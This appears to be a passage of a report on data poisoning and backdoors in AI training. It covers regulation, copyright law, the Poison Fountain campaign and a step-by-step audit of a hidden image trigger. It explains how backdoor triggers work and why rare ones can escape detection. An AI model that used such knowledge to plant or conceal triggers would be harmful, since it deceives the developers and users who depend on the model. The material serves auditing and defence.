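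NIST accepts that people alter training data for good reasons. It describes auditors who insert canaries to measure how much private information a model leaks. It notes that artists can use poisoning tools to protect their copyright, but warns that the same tools "may become harmful in the hands of people with malicious intent". It recommends that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes so that downloaders can check for tampering. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, but it can't reveal a trigger that the publisher planted.

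Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses poisoning of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a non-binding summary, lists data and model poisoning among the cyberattacks that developers should take measures to prevent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article starts to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A draft European standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, includes measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training dataset" where appropriate.

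Article 15 has no exception for provenance marks, but it is arguable whether it covers all of them. According to a summary by the software company Securiti, systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorized third parties" to alter their outputs. The preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, refers to "malicious third parties". A developer who accepts a licence that discloses a mark has arguably authorised it. An owner who hides a mark in public data has no such agreement, even if the motive is harmless. In either case, Article 15 puts duties on the developers of AI systems and doesn't forbid owners to plant marks, though a developer who complies with it could still erase an owner's mark.

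US copyright law might protect a mark from removal. Section 1202 of title 17 of the US Code forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information" without authority, if the person knows or has reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. This includes the work's title, the names of its author and owner, its terms of use, and numbers or symbols that refer to these. The section does not mention dataset marks. An owner could argue that a mark is a symbol identifying the owner, and a trainer could reply that people without the key can't learn anything from a secret pattern. The owner's argument is also harder to apply to the many defences that remove the mark from a trained model but leave copies of the data unchanged.

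News publishers' 2024 lawsuits against OpenAI under this section concerned items such as authors' names and copyright notices, so they don't settle how a court would treat a hidden trigger. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* presents its signals as a way to reduce disputes, but its references include no statute or court case.

### Campaigns that declare a harmful aim

Some people who poison data say openly that they want to do damage. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project says on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous insider called it a weapon.

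Research on poisoning helped to inspire Poison Fountain, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Such findings had already reached a wide audience. For example, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* that a few hundred documents are enough to poison even the largest models. By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement and calling data poisoning both a form of protest and a real security concern.

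Poison Fountain's buggy code has no trigger, so it is closer to what NIST calls availability poisoning than to a backdoor. But the campaign is a useful contrast with a provenance mark, because its stated aim is the main evidence of its purpose. The code alone could look much like the work of a careless programmer. The stated aim is also more believable than an owner's assurance that a mark is harmless, because people have an obvious reason to deny a harmful aim and little reason to invent one. But stating an aim doesn't show that the campaign works, and Futurism notes that nobody knows how many sites will join or how easily AI companies can filter out the code.

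Tools such as Nightshade and Glaze fall between dataset watermarks and backdoor poisoning. Artists use them to alter their own work in order to interfere with AI training, with the declared aim of protecting that work. A change that was honestly declared can still harm models, so an auditor has to consider its effect as well as its aim.

### Auditing one trigger

Suppose a port operator buys an image classifier to sort pictures from its cameras. The operator's auditor scans the model and finds that a small pattern in the corner of an image makes the model label ships as trucks. The audit then has five steps, and each can go wrong.

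**1. Recovering the payload.** The auditor adds the pattern to several hundred pictures from every class, varies its size and position, and records the model's answers. The pattern could be something the model learned by accident, such as a truck dealer's logo. The auditor could also miss part of the payload if it appears only rarely or requires a second condition, which is a particular problem with language models. If 300 responses contain no harmful command, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. One of the weaker triggers that Hu and colleagues planted produced its command in 0.4% of responses. If responses were independent, an auditor who sampled 300 of them would miss such a command about 30% of the time.

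An auditor can look for a dated declaration of the mark by asking the model's developer where the training data came from, then checking the licences and any registries. If a registry holds sealed records and shows only their hashes, the auditor can't search it by trigger and has to ask the dataset owners to open their records. The auditor should do this before describing the pattern to anyone, because someone who heard the description could then claim the pattern as their own. The auditor may find nothing because the owner never registered the mark, or because the developer's list of sources is incomplete.

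**3. Checking that the declaration matches.** Suppose the university opens a record that names the checkerboard and the label "truck". The auditor recomputes the hash, confirms that the date is earlier than the dataset's release, and tries the declared trigger on the model. The scanner's pattern needn't match the declared trigger pixel for pixel, so the auditor could mistake two backdoors with the label "truck", one planted by the university and one by an attacker, for a single backdoor. To check for this, the auditor could remove the declared backdoor from a copy of the model and test the scanner's pattern again. If the pattern still works, there may be a second backdoor. If it stops working, a second backdoor can't be ruled out, because removing one backdoor can disable others.

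**4. Test for further triggers.** The auditor scans for other labels and other kinds of trigger, and asks the university for the original images to compare with the marked ones. The scan can raise a false alarm or miss a trigger. The comparison covers only the university's data, and the model may have learned from many other sources. So an auditor who finds no more triggers can report that result but can't rule out others.

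Whether to keep, confine or remove the trigger depends on both what it could do in this system and who planted it.

| Finding | Action | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, with no harmful effect in this use | Keep it | The trigger leaks, or someone later uses the model for a more sensitive task |
| Declared, but able to cause harm here | Confine it by blocking the pattern in live inputs and leaving an unfiltered copy with a neutral party for the owner's test | The filter misses a variant of the pattern |
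| Undeclared, or with a payload that is dangerous even when contained | Save a copy as evidence, then remove it | The removal is incomplete or erases another owner's mark |

If the declaration were verified, the port operator could confine the checkerboard instead of removing it, but should not ignore it. The university planted the pattern only to recognise its data, but anyone who learned it could hide a ship from a system that counts arrivals. If the cameras control anything that could injure people, the operator should remove the trigger despite the declaration and tell the university, which would otherwise lose its evidence without knowing why.
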